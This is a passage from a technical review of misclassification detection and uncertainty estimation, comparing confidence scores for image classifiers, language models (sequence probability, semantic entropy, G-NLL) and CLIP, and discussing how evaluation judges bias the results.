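| SVHN | 96.1% | 97.3% | 92.9% | 88.1% |

The ViT and the CNN are "on par" when averaged over the six datasets, with the ViT ahead by 0.3 points, but on single datasets either one leads by up to seven points.

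Jaeger and colleagues are right that most of the ViT's gain over the CNN comes from making fewer errors, as the formula for AUGRC shows. On CIFAR-100 the formula gives 60.7 for the CNN and 11.0 for the ViT, with values multiplied by 1,000. Giving the CNN the ViT's accuracy but keeping its own failure AUROC would lower its AUGRC to 13.3, a drop equal to 95% of the improvement. Changing the failure AUROC first and the accuracy second puts accuracy's share at 88%. On BREEDS and CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives a share between 81% and 97%.

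This is compatible with Galil and colleagues' finding that networks differ widely in how well they rank errors. Jaeger and colleagues compared one fine-tuned ViT with small CNNs (they note that their CNN results do not represent the best available), and MSP worked as a confidence score for all of them. Galil and colleagues included many networks for which it did not. The ViTs they praise came from three training recipes, and the other ViTs ranked errors no better than the rest of the networks. When training recipes vary this much, ranking performance will differ widely even if architecture contributes little.

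The two studies also differ in how much pretraining could matter. ImageNet is already large, and pretraining on even more photographs barely changed the ranking there. Jaeger and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ViT on much smaller datasets, where pretraining gives a big advantage in accuracy, but their CNNs for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were not pretrained. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier, who followed the same protocol in 2025, found that the leading scores for unknown classes also differed between a VGG-13 trained from scratch and a fine-tuned ViT, which suggests that the learned features help determine which score works.

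### What downloaded networks cannot separate

Networks in a pretrained library come from different developers, who usually adopt a newer training recipe, more data and a larger input size along with a new architecture. A difference between two families may therefore come from any of these. EfficientNet-V2 is the worst family in Galil and colleagues' survey but does much better after normalisation, so its architecture had not prevented it from learning which images were hard.

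In the XCiT family, the relationship between network size and failure detection depended on the training recipe. Among 28 XCiTs trained without distillation, larger networks tended to be worse at separating their errors from their correct predictions, with a rank correlation of −0.79 between size and failure AUROC. Among 28 distilled XCiTs, the correlation was 0.35. Someone who examined only the undistilled networks could have concluded that the architecture does not benefit from scale.

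Many of the families are also small. Galil and colleagues report separate correlations for 43 groups of networks, six of which contain only four networks. Four networks ranked at random would show a perfect correlation, positive or negative, one time in twelve, so the correlation of 1.00 for the four distilled PiT transformers means little.

The paired comparisons avoid most of these problems because they change only one method, which makes the distillation result the most trustworthy in the survey. But they exist only where a developer published both versions, and no pair covers CutMix, dropout or batch size in the ViT recipes. Testing those would require training the same ViT several times and changing one of the three each time.

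Both surveys also tested on the ImageNet validation images, which developers have used for years to compare and select networks. Cattelan and Silva point out that developers often tune for accuracy on these images at the expense of log-loss, which would produce the accurate labels and poor probabilities they found. The frequency of broken rankings may therefore reflect the habits of ImageNet developers up to 2023 more than neural networks in general. The 69% share need not hold for newer networks, or for networks that a hospital trains on its own scans.

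## Tests on language and vision-language models

In the image benchmarks, few methods were consistently better than the maximum softmax probability (MSP) at ranking ordinary errors. Text classifiers also end in one softmax, so the theory behind the MSP applies to them unchanged. A language model that writes its answer is harder to score, because it computes a new softmax for every token (a word or part of a word). Researchers have to combine the token probabilities into one score and also decide whether a freely worded answer is correct.

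### Text classification and multiple-choice questions

*Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2022) compared softmax confidence, MC dropout and distance-based scores on transformers, the network design behind current language models. Kostenok, Cherniavskii and Zaytsev (2023) still described most classical uncertainty methods as quite weak for text classification. In *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformers' Predictions via Topological Analysis of the Attention Matrices*, they looked for a better signal in the attention matrices, which record how strongly each token draws on the others.

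Multiple-choice exams offer a later test that is close to classification. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, included one such exam, MMLU, in a benchmark of about 30 scores. They discard outputs in order of uncertainty, plot the average quality of the rest, and compare the area under this curve with the areas for a random and a perfect order:

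$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{score}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{perfect}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. When answers are scored as right or wrong and all coverages are included, it equals one minus the normalised AURC of Cattelan and Silva.

On MMLU, the probability of the chosen answer had a PRR of 0.52 with Stable LM 2 (12 billion parameters) and 0.47 with Mistral 7B. The best score based on comparing several sampled answers reached 0.39 and 0.43. The Mahalanobis distance was no better than chance, at −0.02 and −0.04. These results agree with those on images. Sampling adds little when the answer is hardly more than a letter, because the softmax output already contains the probabilities that the samples would estimate.

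### The probability of a written answer

For longer answers, the analogue of the MSP is the probability of the whole sequence of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$ given the question $x$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_1, \dots, y_{l-1}, x)$$

The score should be computed on the most probable sequence. Finding that sequence exactly would mean searching an enormous number of candidates, so it is usually approximated by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. Papers on language models call this score maximum sequence probability and also abbreviate it to MSP.

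Sequence probability falls as an answer gets longer because each extra token multiplies it by a number below 1. A ten-token sentence in which each token has a probability of 0.95 scores 0.60, less than a one-word answer at 0.70. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens, but the average can hide uncertainty about the token that matters. If nine tokens are nearly certain and the tenth, a date, has a probability of 0.5, the length-normalised probability is $0.5^{1/10}$, or 0.93, higher than a one-word answer at 0.90.

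Paraphrase also distorts it, since several wordings of one answer share the probability. Suppose a model could answer two questions as follows.

| Question | Possible answers and their probabilities | Sequence probability | Entropy over wordings | Entropy over meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | "Canberra" 0.45, "It's Canberra" 0.25, "The capital is Canberra" 0.20, "Sydney" 0.10 | 0.45 | 1.26 | 0.33 |
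| Year of an event | "1912" 0.60, "1913" 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If these probabilities are accurate, the model's answer is right 90% of the time on the capital and 60% on the year. Sequence probability and the entropy over wordings both rank the year as the safer answer, while the entropy over meanings correctly ranks the capital as safer.

### Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning

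Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced the entropy over meanings as semantic entropy. It takes three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group them by meaning. A separate language-inference model puts two answers together if each follows from the other.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups.

A later variant, discrete semantic entropy, ignores the model's probabilities and uses only the share of answers in each group. With $n_m$ of $N$ answers in group $m$, it is

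$$-\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N} \ln \frac{n_m}{N}.$$

If nine of ten sampled answers are "Canberra" and one is "Sydney", the entropy is 0.33 nats. This variant is zero whenever all the samples agree, so it cannot rank the safest answers. Ten samples would all agree about 60% of the time even if the model gave the main answer a probability of only 0.95.

Semantic entropy samples all its answers from one set of weights, so it measures the spread of a single model's output, which a classifier's softmax shows directly. It is therefore not a Bayesian estimator like MC dropout or an ensemble, which average over several sets of weights. The LM-Polygraph benchmark includes no method that does this, so its results show whether sampling describes a model's output distribution better than one answer does, but not whether Bayesian averaging would help.

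Kuhn and colleagues reported that semantic entropy performed better than ordinary entropy and much better than asking the model to assess itself. Vashurin and colleagues object that many such studies, including Kuhn's, don't compare against the probability of the answer itself, which is often hard to outperform when outputs are short.

### Where sampling wins in LM-Polygraph

Besides MMLU, the benchmark covers questions about a conversation (CoQA), trivia (TriviaQA), school mathematics (GSM8k), news summaries (XSum) and translation into English. The table gives the PRR for Stable LM 2 and then for Mistral 7B. The degree matrix score measures the average agreement in meaning over all pairs of sampled answers. It resembles the pairwise Dice score that worked well for ensembles in medical segmentation, but needs only one model.

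| Task and measure of quality | Sequence probability | Semantic entropy | Degree matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, AlignScore | 0.28, 0.33 | 0.26, 0.29 | 0.37, 0.35 |
| TriviaQA, AlignScore | 0.56, 0.63 | 0.53, 0.58 | 0.63, 0.67 |
| MMLU, accuracy | 0.52, 0.47 | 0.22, 0.39 | 0.35, 0.41 |
| GSM8k, accuracy | 0.35, 0.47 | 0.40, 0.48 | 0.27, 0.34 |
| XSum, AlignScore | −0.09, 0.06 | 0.30, 0.28 | 0.30, 0.30 |
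| German to English, COMET | 0.50, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.40 | 0.41, 0.34 |
| German to English, AlignScore | 0.11, 0.12 | 0.13, 0.15 | 0.31, 0.29 |

Sequence probability beat semantic entropy on all three question sets with short answers and did slightly worse on the mathematics problems. The degree matrix beat both on CoQA and TriviaQA, so sampling can help even with short answers if the score compares the meanings of the sampled answers well.

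Vashurin and colleagues also sorted all the outputs by length. For outputs of one or two characters, sequence probability had a PRR of 0.71, against 0.64 for both sampling scores. Above 210 characters, sequence probability fell to 0.26, while semantic entropy had 0.44 and the degree matrix 0.63. Length and task overlap, since the shortest outputs are mostly exam answers and the longest ones come from tasks such as summarisation and mathematics. The summaries are also a poor test because their average quality was only 0.03 and 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, which left a filter almost no good outputs to keep.

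In the translation rows, the ranking of the methods depends on the quality metric. COMET is a learned metric of translation quality, and AlignScore uses a language model to compare the output with a reference text. The translations and confidence scores are the same in both rows, yet sequence probability beats the degree matrix under COMET and loses clearly under AlignScore. The French translations gave the same reversal with both models. The degree matrix and AlignScore both use models trained to compare meanings, which may partly explain why they agree.

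Some online services return only text, so users cannot compute sequence probability. They can instead sample several answers and use the frequency of the most common one. With GPT-4o-mini, this frequency had the same PRR as a frequency-based semantic entropy on CoQA (0.31), TriviaQA (0.57) and MMLU (0.29). Asking GPT-4o-mini to state its confidence worked better on MMLU, with a PRR of up to 0.44, but not on CoQA or TriviaQA.

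Estimators can also score each factual claim in a long text separately. Vashurin and colleagues had models write biographies and used GPT-4 to check the claims. In English biographies by Mistral 7B, the probability of a claim's tokens detected unsupported claims with an AUROC of 65%, while claim-conditioned probability reached 74%. Claim-conditioned probability swaps in the model's alternatives for each token and counts only those that change or preserve the claim's meaning, which removes uncertainty about wording without sampling whole texts. It also beat token probability in Arabic (73% against 60%), Russian (67% against 59%) and Chinese (61% against 51%).

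### Scoring only the most likely answer

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, gave sequence probability a theoretical basis. They apply the argument for classifiers to whole sequences. Log-loss again leads to entropy, and an equal cost for every mistake leads to

$$1 - \max_y P(y \mid x).$$

They call the greedy approximation G-NLL, the negative log-probability of the greedily decoded answer.

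The derivation treats each wording as a different outcome, so it gives "Canberra" an uncertainty of 0.55 in the example above. If correctness depends on meaning, the same reasoning gives a score equal to the probability of the most likely group of answers, which is 0.90. Aichberger and colleagues also derive this score but leave testing it to later work because it needs several samples. Their theory therefore supports using the largest probability instead of entropy more firmly than it supports using one answer instead of several.

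Their practical argument is that entropy is hard to estimate. To estimate it within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ by sampling from the model itself, it is enough to draw

$$N \ge \frac{(b-a)^2}{2\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

answers, where $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest possible log-probabilities. With a range of 10, an error of 0.5 and 95% certainty, that is 738 answers. Finding a sequence almost as probable as the best one takes about ten if such sequences hold 30% of the probability. The entropy bound is a worst case and overstates the number needed in practice. In a simulation with 20 tokens and sequences of length four, where the exact values are computable, greedy decoding usually came close to the true maximum, while entropy estimates still varied widely after several samples.

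They then tested G-NLL against entropy scores computed from ten samples. The six models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and Falcon Mamba with 7 billion, each before and after instruction tuning. Some questions came from TriviaQA, and the others were school mathematics problems and Google searches. The table averages the failure AUROC over the models.

| Answers and judge | Entropy over wordings | Discrete semantic entropy | G-NLL |
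|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrases, word overlap with the reference | 77.9% | 80.7% | 82.6% |
| Short phrases, language model as judge | 69.1% | 70.9% | 72.0% |
| Full sentences, language model as judge | 56.3% | 60.6% | 61.7% |

G-NLL, which uses one answer where the sampling scores use ten, had the highest AUROC in 13 of the 18 combinations of model, answer style and judge. Its lead over the best sampling score was statistically significant in five. All the scores were weak on full-sentence answers, where the best average AUROC was 12 points above chance. For the instruction-tuned Llama with 70 billion parameters, G-NLL had an AUROC of 56.2% on these answers, against 60.0% for discrete semantic entropy.

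These models, like those in LM-Polygraph, are from 2024 or earlier. Current models often write long reasoning before the answer, and the probability of the whole text could depend more on its wording than on its conclusion.

### How the judge changes the comparison

The first two rows of the table use the same answers and confidence scores. Changing only the judge lowered the AUROCs by 9 to 11 points and cut G-NLL's lead over discrete semantic entropy from 1.9 points to 1.1. Word overlap may favour G-NLL because it can mark a correct answer as wrong when its wording is unusual, and unusual wording also has a low probability.

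Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, studied this problem directly. They separate random mistakes by the judge from systematic ones. If a judge flips each verdict at random with probability $p$, they give the measured value as

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = (1-2p)\,\text{AUROC} + p .$$

With $p = 0.1$, a true value of 80% becomes 74%. The formula is exact only when half of the answers are wrong. If 10% are wrong, the same noise lowers 80% to about 65%, because many of the answers marked wrong are then correct. In both cases random noise shrinks the gaps between methods without changing their expected order, but a judge that is systematically wrong about certain answers can change it.

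Researchers counted how often each score ranked among the top three on question-answering tests, once using the average of several language-model judges to measure correctness and once using whichever correctness measure gave that score its best result.

| Score | In the top three, average of judges | In the top three, most favourable judge |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56% | 67% |
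| G-NLL | 38% | 69% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |

By choosing the judge, a researcher could make answer length alone look like a leading method. With the judges averaged, length-normalised semantic entropy was in the top three more often than G-NLL, even though all three inventors of G-NLL co-authored the study. Ielanskyi and colleagues write that length normalisation does harm in almost every setting, but their figures show this only for methods that score a single answer, where perplexity does worse than G-NLL. Normalisation helped semantic entropy in their results and, on average, in those of Aichberger and colleagues.

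With a single language model as judge, the standard deviation of a measured AUROC could reach 4 points. Using four judges halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. In the earlier study, G-NLL led discrete semantic entropy by 1.4 points overall. Averaging over that study's 18 combinations reduces random noise, but it cannot remove the bias of a judge used in many of them. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, one of the models under test, judged 12 of the 18.

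Tasks whose outputs can be checked exactly avoid the problem. Ielanskyi and colleagues used programming problems with unit tests and texts that had to meet formal constraints. G-NLL did well on the longer programming outputs, which suggests that length alone does not explain its weakness elsewhere. No score was best across all tasks, and simple scores were often competitive, especially outside question answering.

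### Predicting the failures of CLIP

Vision-language models such as CLIP bring back the single softmax. CLIP turns an image and a set of class names into vectors, and the similarities between the image vector $v$ and the name vectors $t_k$ take the place of logits:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{v \cdot t_k / \tau}}{\sum_j e^{v \cdot t_j / \tau}}$$

CLIP learns the temperature $\tau$ during pretraining. The largest $p_k$ is called the maximum concept matching (MCM) score and is the same as the MSP. Users can supply any list of classes without retraining the model, so the difficulty of the task depends on the list.

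Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025) argue in *ViLU* that MCM is a strong baseline when CLIP classifies accurately but gets worse when accuracy is low or the classes are very similar. In their example, CLIP labels an American Eskimo dog a Siberian husky with high confidence. MCM uses only the probabilities, not which classes are competing, though some class names may be much easier to confuse than others.

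ViLU is a small network that learns to predict CLIP's errors while CLIP stays frozen. Its inputs are the image vector, the vector of the predicted name and a mixture of all the candidate name vectors, weighted according to the image. It is trained to predict whether CLIP's label was right or wrong, and errors get a weight of $\ln(1 + \text{correct}/\text{wrong})$, based on the counts in each batch. At 80% accuracy, an error counts 1.6 times as much as a correct prediction. ConfidNet instead predicts the probability of the correct class. Lafon and colleagues found that predicting whether CLIP was right worked better than predicting its loss.

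ViLU's developers tested it on 16 datasets, including ordinary image classification and large collections of captioned images, mainly with the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. Existing methods struggled to beat MCM, which matches the results for image classifiers. They report that ViLU improved on MCM significantly and consistently, and also beat BayesVLM, which applies a Laplace approximation to CLIP's similarities. However, ViLU learns from examples of CLIP's successes and failures, whereas MCM needs no labelled images. If independent tests confirm the gain, CLIP's vectors contain information about its errors that the largest probability leaves out, as the features of the CAMELYON network did for ConfidNet.
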